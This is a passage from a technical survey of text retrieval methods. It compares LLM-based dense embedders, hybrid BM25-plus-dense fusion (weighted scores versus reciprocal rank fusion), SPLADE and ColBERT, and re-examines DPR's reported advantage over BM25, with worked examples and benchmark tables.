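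The largest change was to replace BERT with a text-generating language model. BERT's base version has 110 million parameters, while RepLLaMA (2023) is a fine-tuned Llama model with seven billion. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* that such models now dominate the main retrieval benchmarks. They trace the development of these models from RepLLaMA and LLM2Vec to Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding family.

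The new models need a different way of producing a single vector. In a text-generating model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so a marker at the start would contain no information about the rest of the text. Many embedders therefore use the vector of the last token, which can draw on all the others. Some developers remove the restriction so every token can draw on the whole text, then average the token vectors. NV-Embed-v2, which NVIDIA built on the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, uses an additional trained layer to combine them.

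Many of these models also accept an instruction before the query, such as a request to find passages that answer a medical question. This lets one model handle several kinds of search, but Velev and Spitz found some models extremely sensitive to the instruction's wording. When they used one general prompt for all datasets, KaLM-Embedding scored 0.09 below its published nDCG@10 on BEIR, and they suspect the prompt caused the gap.

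Progress has been uneven. On MS MARCO, Velev and Spitz measured an MRR@10 of 0.275 for ANCE, 0.340 for TAS-B and 0.389 for NV-Embed-v2. The smallest Qwen3-Embedding model, released four years after TAS-B and several times its size, scored only 0.309, but it is a general-purpose model, while TAS-B was trained mainly on MS MARCO. Larger models also haven't fully solved the problem of different wording. Li and colleagues found that replacing query words with synonyms still caused difficulty for every model family they tested.

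### The strongest embedders of late 2026

Developers compare embedding models on public leaderboards, the best known of which is the community-maintained Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that MTEB fixes the datasets and measures so that scores from different models are directly comparable. MTEB also tests tasks such as classification and clustering, so a high average does not guarantee good retrieval. A newer leaderboard, RTEB, covers only retrieval.

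NVIDIA's models have ranked first on both MTEB and RTEB. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025) reports that its model led the multilingual MTEB leaderboard in late 2025. In July 2026 the company released Nemotron 3 Embed, whose eight-billion-parameter version took first place on RTEB. NVIDIA (2026) built it on Ministral 3, a language model from the French company Mistral, and removed the restriction that stops tokens from drawing on later ones. NVIDIA reports an RTEB score of 78.5 for this version and 72.4 for a one-billion-parameter version. Oldridge (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, reports that the family still had state-of-the-art results on RTEB on November 30, 2026. The newest version can also embed images of documents.

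Its closest commercial rival may be Embed 5 Pro, which the Canadian company Cohere released in September 2026. Cohere's *Embed 5* announcement reports the highest average of any model the company tested, with particular strength on financial documents and PDFs. That average and the RTEB score come from different tests, so comparing them does not show which model is better.

Smaller models remain useful for anyone without powerful hardware. *Bekko Embedding* (2026), an article on compact multilingual retrievers, recommends multi-billion-parameter models to those who can run them fast enough, but also lists several alternatives with 100 to 600 million parameters, including Google's EmbeddingGemma. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports that the second version, which also handles images and audio, beats much larger models on some text tests but is slightly worse in English than the first version.

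### What learned embeddings cost

Training data is the first expense. DPR used about 59,000 pairs from Natural Questions, in which paid annotators had marked the answers. Nemotron 3 Embed used more than 50 million training samples. NVIDIA generated some of these by having other language models write questions for existing documents or invent whole question-and-answer pairs. An organisation that downloads a finished model avoids this expense unless its documents are so unusual that the model needs further training.

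Changing the model also means embedding every passage again and rebuilding the index, because vectors from two separately trained models are not comparable. The tenth number in one model's vector has no relation to the tenth number in another's. Further training of the passage encoder requires the same work, since the stored vectors no longer match what the encoder would produce. For DPR's 21 million passages, embedding and indexing took about 17 hours in total.

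Hosted models have made embedding a collection fairly cheap. DPR's collection contains about 2.1 billion words, or perhaps 2.8 billion tokens. Embedding it with Cohere's smaller model, Embed 5 Fast, would cost about $220 at $0.08 per million tokens. Switching to the new index may be the greater inconvenience, because the system has to store both indexes and keep the old one in service until the new one is ready.

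Developers can avoid some of this work by keeping the passage vectors fixed. In one experiment, Karpukhin and colleagues trained only the question encoder, so their index remained valid. Nemotron 3.5 Embed leaves the text embeddings of Nemotron 3 Embed unchanged, so users can add images without re-embedding their text. Cohere's two models share one embedding space, which lets a company index its documents with the more accurate model and embed queries with the faster one.

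Memory use grows with the length of the vectors. At the usual four bytes per number, the vectors alone take up the following space:

| Model | Numbers per vector | One million vectors | 21 million passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma 2, shortened | 256 | 1.0 GB | 21.5 GB |
| DPR | 768 | 3.1 GB | 64.6 GB |
| Nemotron 3 Embed 8B, shortened | 1,024 | 4.1 GB | 86.1 GB |
| Nemotron 3 Embed 8B | 4,096 | 16.4 GB | 344.3 GB |

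The shortened vectors come from models trained to put the most useful information in the first numbers, so a system can discard the rest. With Nemotron, the user keeps the first 1,024 or 2,048 numbers and rescales the vector to length 1. *EmbeddingGemma 2* reports very little loss of accuracy at 256 numbers. Storing each number in one byte instead of four would cut any figure in the table by three quarters. Cohere also offers such lower-precision vectors.

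DPR's search index also uses memory to link each passage to 512 neighbours. If each link takes four bytes, the links add at least 43 gigabytes to the 64.6 gigabytes for the vectors. Karpukhin and colleagues ran the index on a server with 512 gigabytes of memory.

Approximate search uses these links to avoid comparing the question with every vector, which would take about 16 billion multiplications for DPR and 86 billion for full-length Nemotron vectors. A setting called search depth controls how many promising candidates are kept during the search. Increasing it reduces the number of missed passages but slows answers. Researchers often test on collections small enough for exact search, as Li and colleagues did, so their scores do not account for the passages that a large system would miss.

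Large embedders also take time to process the query itself. On a machine with four high-end graphics processors, Velev and Spitz measured an average of 154 milliseconds per query for retrievers built on text-generating models, against 75 for dense retrievers as a whole and 28 for BM25. These times include a share of the time to load the index. The most accurate model was sometimes only slightly better than a much faster one. On BEIR, NV-Embed-v2 scored 0.612 and took 159 milliseconds per query, while GTE, a much smaller BERT-style model, scored 0.587 and took 37.

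## The case for combining them or using a third kind of retriever

A hybrid retriever runs both a BM25 search and a single-vector dense search, then merges the results. Two other designs, learned sparse retrieval and late interaction, combine word-by-word matching with learned meaning in one retriever.

The argument for a hybrid is that each retriever finds passages the other misses. *The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026) compares BM25 with a small dense retriever, BGE-small, on seven BEIR datasets. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, both retrievers placed a relevant document in the top ten for 41.5% of queries. The dense retriever alone did so for 22.5%, and BM25 alone for 6.3%. BM25 alone succeeded on at most 7% of queries in each of the seven datasets, which limits how much a hybrid can gain from queries where the dense retriever finds no relevant document in its top ten. Any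 other gains must come from better ordering of the results.

### Adding the scores

The most direct way to merge two rankings is to add the scores with a weight:

hybrid score = α × dense score + (1 − α) × BM25 score

The two scores have different scales, since cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1 and BM25 has no upper limit. Suppose the engineer who searched for "E4127 pump" also has a dense retriever. Passages A, B and C keep their earlier BM25 scores, and a new passage D describes a worn impeller without using either search term. The cosine similarities are invented.

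| Passage | BM25 | Cosine | Raw scores, α = 0.5 | Rescaled, α = 0.5 | Rescaled, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Code and "pump" | 12.20 | 0.72 | 6.46 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| B. "pump" six times | 6.46 | 0.80 | 3.63 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| C. Code only | 8.29 | 0.55 | 4.42 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| D. Neither word | 0 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Adding the raw scores gives the same order as BM25 alone, so the dense retriever has no effect on the ranking. The last two columns use min-max normalisation, which rescales each retriever's scores so that its lowest candidate gets 0 and its highest gets 1. With equal weights, B and D move above C. With α = 0.7, B also moves above A, even though B never mentions the code.

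A fixed weight can't put raw BM25 scores on the same scale as dense scores, because BM25's range changes with the number and rarity of the query's words. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (Bruch, Gai and Ingber, 2022) found that adding raw BM25 scores made rankings much worse on datasets the dense retriever was trained on. The choice of normalisation method mattered much less. The paper proved that, for any one query, switching between common methods has the same effect as changing the weight α.

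The best α varies between collections. Bruch and colleagues give the dense score a weight of 0.8, whereas *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), which describes a biomedical question-answering system, reports a weight of 0.6 for BM25 after tests on validation data.

### Merging by rank

Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) avoids the problem of scale by ignoring the scores and using only the ranks:

RRF score = 1 / (60 + BM25 rank) + 1 / (60 + dense rank)

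A passage that ranks 1st in one list and 40th in the other scores 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264. A passage that ranks 10th and 12th scores 1/70 + 1/72 = 0.0282, so a passage ranked fairly high in both lists can outscore one ranked very high in only one.

That result depends on the constant. With 10 instead of 60, the first passage would score 0.111 and the second 0.095, reversing their order. *Retrieval-Enhanced Named Entity Recognition* (2024) notes that 60 gave the best average result in the 2009 paper that introduced RRF, but that the best value depends on the application.

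RRF usually gives a passage nothing for a list it doesn't appear in. A passage that BM25 ranks first but the dense retriever doesn't return scores 0.0164, slightly less than the 0.0167 for a passage ranked 60th in both lists. RRF can therefore rank an exact match for an error code low if the dense retriever missed it.

RRF is nevertheless the usual choice in commercial and open-source software. When Chauhan and Agarwal surveyed documentation in September 2026, RRF was the recommended or only method in Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and LangChain's hybrid retriever. OpenSearch defaults to averaging normalised scores, and Weaviate switched its default from rank-based to score-based fusion after internal tests.

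Bruch and colleagues compared the two methods on nine datasets, using BM25 and MiniLM, a small dense model. Four of their scores are shown below. They measure nDCG over the top 1,000 results, so they are not comparable with nDCG@10 scores.

| Dataset | BM25 | Dense | RRF | Weighted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.309 | 0.441 | 0.425 | 0.454 |
| Natural Questions | 0.382 | 0.505 | 0.514 | 0.542 |
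| FEVER | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.721 | 0.744 |
| HotpotQA | 0.682 | 0.520 | 0.675 | 0.699 |

Weighted scores beat RRF on all nine datasets. On MS MARCO and HotpotQA, RRF did worse than the better retriever on its own. Bruch and colleagues attribute this to lost information, since RRF gives a passage that leads by a wide margin the same score as one that barely leads. To test this, they replaced the ranks with smooth estimates, so that passages with almost equal scores received almost equal ranks. This version beat standard RRF on every dataset.

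Tuning RRF's constants did not solve the problem. Setting them to 10 for BM25 and 4 for the dense retriever raised the score on MS MARCO from 0.425 to 0.451 but lowered the score on FEVER from 0.721 to 0.649.

### A test on financial documents

*From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) is one of the larger comparisons of complete retrieval set-ups. Its benchmark has 23,088 questions about 7,318 company filings and reports that mix text with tables. Each question has one correct document and a numerical answer. The researchers indexed each document whole, at an average length of about 920 tokens. The dense retriever was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and the hybrid used RRF with a constant of 60.

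The paper counts ten strategies but gives results for nine. Four of them use a language model to improve the search:

- HyDE has the model write a made-up answer and searches with its embedding.
- Multi-query search adds three rewordings of the question and merges the results.
- Contextual retrieval puts a model-written summary in front of each document before indexing. The researchers tried it with both the dense retriever and the hybrid.
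- Corrective RAG has the model grade the retrieved documents and rewrite the question if none is clearly relevant.

| Strategy | Recall@5 | MRR@3 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyDE | 0.544 | 0.318 | 0.433 |
| Dense | 0.587 | 0.351 | 0.466 |
| Contextual dense | 0.615 | 0.373 | 0.490 |
| Multi-query | 0.640 | 0.397 | 0.506 |
| BM25 | 0.644 | 0.411 | 0.515 |
| Corrective RAG | 0.658 | 0.415 | 0.536 |
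| Hybrid | 0.695 | 0.433 | 0.551 |
| Contextual hybrid | 0.717 | 0.454 | 0.571 |
| Hybrid with reranker | 0.816 | 0.605 | 0.683 |

The hybrid put the right document in the top five for 69.5% of questions, about 5 percentage points more than BM25 and 11 more than the dense retriever. Most of the gain over BM25 came from the TAT-DQA part of the benchmark, where recall@5 rose from 0.566 to 0.647. On FinQA, it rose only from 0.729 to 0.737.

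The researchers used a paired bootstrap test to check that the differences were not due to chance. The test resampled the original questions 10,000 times and measured how often the difference between two methods persisted. The differences between BM25, dense and hybrid retrieval were all significant at p < 0.001 after correction for multiple comparisons. With so many questions, even the 0.004 gap in recall between BM25 and multi-query search was significant, so a significant difference here may not matter in practice.

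BM25's lead over the dense retriever might have been larger with better software. The researchers used the Rank-BM25 package and split text only at spaces, which leaves punctuation attached to words. Chauhan and Agarwal found that, on their own datasets, Rank-BM25 scored 0.01 to 0.20 lower in nDCG@10 than a standard Lucene-based BM25.

Recall@5 also depended on the merging method, at 0.726 with equal-weighted scores and 0.695 with RRF. Switching from RRF to equal weighting adds no running cost, and it improved retrieval more than having a language model summarise all 7,318 documents.

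Reranking produced the largest improvement. Cohere's Rerank 4 Pro reordered the hybrid's top 50 documents and raised recall@5 to 0.816. The researchers did not rerank BM25 or dense results separately, so it is unclear from this experiment how much the hybrid contributed to that figure. It is also puzzling that recall@5 fell to 0.458 when the reranker received 20 documents instead of 50, since the hybrid's top 20 contained the right document for 87.7% of questions.

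Answer accuracy improved less than retrieval did. GPT-4.1-mini gave the right number for 25.1% of questions with BM25's top five documents, 25.7% with the dense retriever's and 28.2% with the hybrid's. It reached only 35.0% even when given the correct document.

### When fusion hurts

Merging helps most when the two retrievers are about equally good. If one is much weaker, its mistakes can displace the other's correct results. *Balancing the Blend* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "weakest link" effect. On the argument collection Touché-2020, BM25 had an nDCG@10 of 0.650 and the dense retriever BGE-M3 had 0.390. Merging them with RRF gave 0.604.

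This happened in one of their examples, where the query was "france second world war normandy" and the relevant pages were about military events. BM25 ranked a war cemetery in Bayeux first and an American cemetery third, and the dense retriever ranked the American cemetery second. RRF put the two cemeteries at the top. The merged list scored 0.604 for this query, lower than both BM25 (0.624) and the dense retriever (0.784).

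Chauhan and Agarwal found the same dependence on balance. Four of their seven datasets illustrate it, with nDCG@10 for BM25, BGE-small and the two ways of merging them:

| Dataset | BM25 | Dense | RRF | Weighted scores, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 0.656 | 0.666 | 0.801 | 0.717 |
| NFCorpus | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.357 | 0.355 |
| FiQA | 0.236 | 0.385 | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| ArguAna | 0.414 | 0.595 | 0.555 | 0.603 |

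RRF beat the dense retriever only on TREC-COVID and NFCorpus, where BM25 and the dense retriever scored almost the same. On the other five datasets, the dense retriever led BM25 by about 0.04 or more, and RRF scored lower than the dense retriever alone. RRF also did worse on those five than combining weighted scores. About half of that gap came from giving both retrievers equal weight, and the rest came from using their ranks instead of their scores. The gain on TREC-COVID is large, but that dataset has only 50 queries.

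Weighted scores beat the dense retriever on all seven datasets, by 0.008 to 0.051. Depending on the dataset, they ranked documents better than the dense retriever alone for 12–72% of queries but worse for 8–21%. Chauhan and Agarwal call such losses the "fusion tax". For most of the queries with worse rankings, the relevant documents moved down but stayed in the top ten. That should do less harm when a reader model receives all ten than when a person looks only at the first result.

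The losses persisted with a stronger dense retriever. With a newer model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, weighted fusion lowered the average score on ArguAna from 0.674 to 0.638. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on BRIGHT, the benchmark of long queries that require reasoning. Adding BM25 helped dense retrievers with an nDCG@10 below about 0.20 but harmed the strongest ones, because it promoted irrelevant documents that shared words with the query.

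Chauhan and Agarwal trained a classifier to predict when merging would help, so that results could be merged only in those cases. It used 17 features, such as query length and the gap between the top two scores. On datasets it had not seen, it never did better than merging every time. A wide gap between the dense retriever's top two scores predicted that merging was safe where that retriever was dominant, but predicted that merging would fail on TREC-COVID.

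### What the second retriever costs

The main practical objection to hybrids is that they require tuning another setting, running a second search and maintaining a second index. How much this extra work matters depends on which retriever the system already has.

Adding BM25 to a dense system takes little computing time. On a desktop computer without a separate graphics card, Chauhan and Agarwal measured 1.1 to 4.3 milliseconds per BM25 query and less than 0.1 milliseconds for merging the results. Indexing 171,000 abstracts took 11.5 seconds. Adding a dense retriever to a BM25 system takes much longer, because they estimated that embedding the same abstracts on that computer would take 71 minutes with BGE-small and 9.7 hours with BGE-large. The two searches can run in parallel, but the system must then wait for the slower one.

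A system that merges scores needs little tuning data because it has only one weight to set. Bruch and colleagues found that less than 5% of each dataset's training queries was enough. Chauhan and Agarwal suggest labelling 200 to 400 typical queries to see which retriever is stronger and by how much. Without labels, they consider a weight of 0.6 to 0.7 on the dense score a reasonable default. Choosing the weight on six datasets and applying it to the seventh usually lowered accuracy by no more than 0.014.

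Maintenance is a stronger objection to combining sparse and dense retrievers, because every document addition, change or deletion must be made in both indexes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments measured only the resources needed to build indexes, not to keep them up to date.

A good reranker may also make the second retriever unnecessary. Chauhan and Agarwal reranked the top 30 results from weighted fusion and from the dense retriever alone. The resulting nDCG@10 scores differed by no more than 0.011 on six datasets, and fusion scored 0.018 higher on TREC-COVID. However, the reranker took about 1.6 seconds per query on their computer, hundreds of times longer than BM25.

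### Learned sparse retrieval: SPLADE

SPLADE, introduced in 2021, addresses BM25's problem with synonyms without a second index. It gives each text a sparse vector, as BM25 does, but a neural network chooses the weights and can include words that the text doesn't contain.

SPLADE reuses BERT's output layer, which most retrievers discard. This layer predicts hidden words by scoring every entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments. *LLMs as Sparse Retrievers* (2025) explains that SPLADE applies the layer to each token of a passage. At the token "feline", the layer might give high scores to "feline", "cat" and "animal".

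SPLADE then combines the scores into one weight per vocabulary entry. It sets negative scores to zero and takes ln(1 + score), which stops a few large values from dominating, much as saturation does in BM25. The first version sums the results over all tokens. According to *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025), the second version takes the maximum instead and also learns from a reranker by distillation.

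The passage "A feline's lifespan is fifteen years" scored zero with BM25 for the question about how long cats live. If the passage's highest score at any token is 4 for "cat" and 2 for "live", the weights are ln(1 + 4) = 1.61 and ln(1 + 2) = 1.10. If the question's weights are 1.8 for "cat" and 1.2 for "live", the dot product is 1.61 × 1.8 + 1.10 × 1.2 = 4.22, so the passage no longer scores zero.

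If trained on a ranking loss alone, the network would give some weight to almost every vocabulary entry, and the inverted index would be slow to search. Training therefore combines a ranking loss like DPR's with a sparsity penalty that estimates the number of multiplications a search needs. The penalty averages each term's weight over a batch, squares the average and adds up the squares. A term with a weight of 1 in every passage adds 1 to the penalty, but it adds only 0.01 if it has that weight in one passage out of ten and 0 in the rest. The network learns to avoid terms that would appear in nearly every passage.

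Queries and passages have separate penalties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the query penalty is usually stricter because each extra query term slows the search. *A Dense Representation Framework for Lexical and Semantic Matching* (2022) describes the need to tune both penalties as a drawback.

SPLADE was more accurate than BM25 on six of Chauhan and Agarwal's seven datasets and level with it on the seventh. On FiQA it scored 0.356, much closer to BGE-small's 0.385 than to BM25's 0.236. Replacing BM25 with SPLADE in a weighted hybrid made little difference, changing nDCG@10 by less than 0.025 on every dataset.

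SPLADE is also much slower than BM25 without a graphics card. Encoding a query usually took 17 to 19 milliseconds, and indexing the 171,000 abstracts at ten per second would take nearly five hours. SPLADE uses BERT's tokeniser, so it can match a code such as "E4127" only in fragments.

### Late interaction: ColBERT

A single dense vector has to summarise a whole passage, so details can get lost. ColBERT (Khattab and Zaharia, 2020), which is built on BERT, instead keeps a vector of 128 numbers for every token. Like DPR, it encodes queries and passages separately. It compares their individual tokens afterwards, which is why the method is called "late interaction".

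To score a passage, ColBERT finds the most similar passage token for each query token and adds up those similarities:

score = sum over query tokens of the maximum similarity to any passage token

Here is a simplified example with invented similarities:

| Query token | feline | lifespan | fifteen | years | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| live | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

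The passage scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) describes the formula as a soft form of keyword matching. If similarity were 1 for identical tokens and 0 for all others, the score would be the number of query tokens that appear in the passage.

ColBERT can't compute this sum for millions of passages, so it searches in two stages. It first uses an approximate index to find the token vectors nearest to each query vector, then calculates the full score only for the passages those tokens came from.

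On MS MARCO, which supplied its training data, ColBERT reached an MRR@10 of 0.360 and took 458 milliseconds per query, compared with 0.187 and 62 milliseconds for BM25. When ColBERT only reranked 1,000 BM25 results, it scored 0.349 and took 61 milliseconds, while a conventional BERT reranker scored 0.360 but took 10.7 seconds. A version that Khattab and Zaharia trained with one long vector per text was considerably less accurate, which suggests that the separate token vectors account for much of the benefit.

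Storage is the main drawback. ColBERT's index of 8.8 million MS MARCO passages took up 154 gibibytes (165 gigabytes), even at two bytes per number. DPR's vectors for the same passages would need about 27 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Cutting each ColBERT token vector to 24 numbers reduced storage to 27 gibibytes (29 gigabytes) and lowered MRR@10 only from 0.349 to 0.339. However, Khattab and Zaharia tested this only for reranking. *ColBERTv2* (2021) keeps the same scoring formula but compresses the vectors.

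Newer models have not solved the storage problem. Wang and colleagues report that the same passages take up 2.9 gigabytes as plain text, 13 as learned sparse vectors, 36 as dense vectors and 254 as token vectors before compression.

They recommend using ColBERT's formula to rerank a hybrid's results instead of searching the whole collection with it. On one collection of long documents, this reduced peak memory use by 86%. On DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, the dense retriever scored 0.692 alone and 0.668 after RRF merged its results with BM25's. Reranking the merged candidates with token vectors raised the score to 0.722. On Touché-2020, where the dense retriever was weak, the same procedure scored 0.618, below BM25's 0.650.

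## How large the gap is on familiar questions

DPR's reputation comes from tests on five question datasets. Karpukhin and colleagues searched the same 21 million Wikipedia passages for each dataset. They trained a separate version of DPR on each one, and another on the four other than SQuAD combined. The table gives top-20 and top-100 accuracy on the test questions, as percentages.

| Dataset | BM25, top 20 | DPR (own dataset), top 20 | DPR (four datasets), top 20 | BM25, top 100 | DPR (own dataset), top 100 | DPR (four datasets), top 100 |
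|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 85.0 | 84.7 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 81.4 | 82.9 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 79.8 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 89.1 | 93.9 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 63.2 | 51.6 | 80.0 | 77.2 | 67.6 |

When trained separately on each dataset, DPR led BM25 in top-20 accuracy by 9 to 19 points on four of the five datasets and trailed by 5.6 points on SQuAD. Its leads were smaller in top-100 accuracy because a longer list gives the weaker retriever more chances to include an answer. On Natural Questions, the lead fell from 19.3 points to 11.7.

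### Why BM25 won on SQuAD

SQuAD began as a reading comprehension test. Annotators wrote questions about a Wikipedia paragraph while looking at it, so they often reused its words, which helps BM25. For example, one annotator asked which other motoring club chose to "simplify the divide", a phrase that means little to anyone who hasn't read the paragraph.

*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019), which introduced ORQA, draws a more general distinction between questions from people who wanted to know the answer, as in Natural Questions, WebQuestions and CuratedTREC, and questions from people who already knew it, as in trivia and SQuAD. People who already know the answer tend to add clues that a real searcher would not have. For example, a trivia question about the name of L. Frank Baum's Hollywood home mentions that he wrote *The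 Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.

ORQA's results follow this division. The scores below are the percentage of questions that each system answered exactly right, using the same type of reader:

| Dataset | Did the question writer know the answer? | BM25 | ORQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | No | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTREC | No | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 47.1 | 45.0 |
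| SQuAD | Yes | 33.2 | 20.2 |

Five datasets are too few to prove the point, since they also differ in other ways. ORQA's vectors were also short, with 128 numbers to DPR's 768, and Lee and colleagues thought the short length made it harder to represent every word of a passage. DPR, with its longer vectors, did beat BM25 on TriviaQA.

The second problem with SQuAD is that its questions come from only 536 articles, so training on them exposes a retriever to very little of Wikipedia. Lee and colleagues took their development questions at random from SQuAD's training set, so these covered the same articles as the training questions. ORQA answered 26.5% of the development questions correctly but only 20.2% of the test questions. BM25 rose from 28.1% on the development questions to 33.2% on the test questions, so the test questions were not simply harder. Lee and colleagues advised researchers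 to stop using SQuAD to train and test systems that learn to retrieve.

DPR's lowest score, 51.6%, comes from the version that had no SQuAD training at all. The fairer in-domain comparison is 63.2% against 68.8%.

In the other datasets, the people asking the questions didn't know the answers, so annotators had to find them, usually with a search tool. Lee and colleagues warn that this can introduce its own moderate bias towards whatever the tool tends to return.

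### How much of the gap came from a weak baseline

In *Another Look at DPR* (2022), Ma, Sun and colleagues at the University of Waterloo repeated the DPR experiments. They ran the released model trained on four datasets with their own search software, Pyserini, and came within about half a point of the original DPR scores on every dataset. But their BM25 scores were higher than the original ones on all five datasets, by an average of 6.6 points at top-20 and 4.6 at top-100.

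The next table shows how this changes DPR's lead at top-20. The last column is the improvement in BM25 divided by the lead that the original paper reported.

| Dataset | BM25, original | BM25, replication | DPR's lead, original | DPR's lead, replication | Share of original lead due to weak BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 20.3 | 16.6 | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 11.9 | 2.5 | 80% |
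| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 62.4 | 20.0 | 12.6 | 37% |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 80.7 | 18.2 | 8.1 | 54% |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | −17.2 | −19.1 | – |

Across the four datasets where DPR won, its average lead fell from 17.6 points to about 10, so the weak baseline accounted for a little over two fifths of the original lead. At top-100, the average lead fell from 10.5 points to 5.1. DPR kept most of its advantage on Natural Questions, the dataset people usually quote, but lost nearly all of it on TriviaQA.

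The remaining differences are statistically significant, but the test Ma and colleagues used does not account for variation between training runs. When they retrained DPR from scratch, the version trained only on CuratedTREC scored 85.1% instead of 79.8%, and the version trained only on WebQuestions scored 71.0% instead of 73.2%. A lead of two or three points could therefore depend partly on the training run. On TriviaQA, the retrained models scored 78.9% and 78.5%, still slightly ahead of BM25.

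Nobody has established why the original BM25 scores were so low, because Karpukhin and colleagues did not release their BM25 code. The formula's settings are an unlikely cause, since Castorini's *Retrieval for Open-Domain QA Datasets*, a page of commands for repeating the Waterloo experiments, uses the same values as the original paper (k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4).

Wrongly split words in the questions do not explain the gap either. In *PyGaggle*, Pradeep, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that DPR's copy of Natural Questions had split some words, turning "don't" into "do n't". Correcting this raised BM25's top-20 accuracy from 63.0% to 64.0%. But the replication had also used the uncorrected questions for DPR, which gained about as much from the correction, reaching 80.6%.

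The weak BM25 may also have held DPR back slightly. Where BM25 chose the training passages, Karpukhin and colleagues could keep only the questions for which it had found an answer. On TriviaQA, that left 60,413 of 78,785 questions, or 76.7%. BM25's reported top-100 accuracy on the test questions was also 76.7%, which suggests that the same faulty search chose the training passages. At the replication's 83.2%, they would have kept about 5,000 more questions. These would probably have made little difference to a model that already had 60,000, but they would have included some that were hard for the weaker search.

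### Fusion and the overlap between the lists

A stronger BM25 also changed the verdict on hybrids. Karpukhin and colleagues had found little benefit from combining the two retrievers' scores. On Natural Questions, the combination scored 78.0% at top-20, against 79.4% for DPR alone. Ma and colleagues found that it helped on every dataset:

| Dataset | BM25, top 20 | DPR, top 20 | Hybrid, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
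| Natural Questions | 62.9 | 79.5 | 82.6 |
| TriviaQA | 76.4 | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| WebQuestions | 62.4 | 75.0 | 77.1 |
| CuratedTREC | 80.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| SQuAD | 71.1 | 52.0 | 75.1 |

The hybrid's reported average gain over the best DPR results was four points, but much of that came from SQuAD, where DPR is weak. On the other four datasets, the hybrid beat DPR by an average of about 2.5 points. The gain on CuratedTREC was statistically significant at top-100 but not at top-20.

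Ma and colleagues suggest that the better BM25 results may explain the disagreement. The weighting may also have mattered. The original paper multiplied DPR's score by 1.1 on every dataset, which is equivalent to weighting BM25 at 0.91 relative to DPR. When Ma and colleagues tuned BM25's weight for each dataset, without normalising the scores, the best values were between 0.3 and 0.7 on the four datasets that DPR had trained on and 28 on SQuAD. If the two teams' BM25 scores were on the same scale, the original hybrid gave BM25 too much weight on those four datasets and far too little on SQuAD.

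To explain why fusion works, Ma and colleagues measured the Jaccard overlap between the two retrievers' results, which is the number of passages in both lists divided by the number in at least one. On Natural Questions, they report an overlap of 6.1 for the top 20 passages and 4.2 for the top 1,000, without a unit. These figures must be percentages, because a Jaccard overlap cannot exceed 1 and a count of shared passages cannot fall as the lists get longer.

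An overlap of 6.1% means that two lists of 20 passages share only about 2.3. Lists that share x passages contain 40 − x different ones, so x / (40 − x) = 0.061. The retrievers shared the most on TriviaQA, about 3.4 of their top 20 passages, and the least on SQuAD, about 1.7.

Two retrievers can return different passages and still succeed on the same questions, because Wikipedia often gives the same fact in several places. Many of the other passages in each list are irrelevant, and whether the retrievers share those doesn't affect accuracy. The gain from fusion is therefore a better guide than the overlap between the lists to how much BM25 adds. On Natural Questions, DPR's top 20 lacked the answer for 20.5% of questions, and adding BM25 reduced this to 17.4%.

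### Passages that contain the answer string by chance

Top-k accuracy counts chance matches as successes. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about the number of districts in Alabama, whose answer is "seven". A passage stating that Alabama is one of seven states with a certain food tax would count as correct.

Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021), in *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, checked how often retrieved passages contain the answer string without supporting the answer. They read DPR's results for 20 training questions from Natural Questions, all with the answer string in at least one of the top three passages. In 30% of cases, the matching passages did not support the answer. For a question about who plays a character in a television series, all three passages included the right actress in a cast list, but without her role.

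Six cases out of 20 give only a very rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Asai and colleagues looked only at DPR, so we can't tell from their result which retriever benefits more from chance matches. If 30% of each retriever's successes on Natural Questions were false, DPR's 16.6-point lead would shrink to 11.6 points. If the rate were 30% for DPR but only 12% for BM25, the lead would disappear.

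Chance matches also become more likely as the list gets longer. In *Rankify*, Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025) ran BM25 on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. The answer string appeared in the top passage for 4.0% of test questions and in the top 100 for 88.8%. Many of the answer strings are probably common enough to appear in a hundred passages by chance, since BM25 is unlikely to have found real evidence for so many questions and almost never ranked it first.

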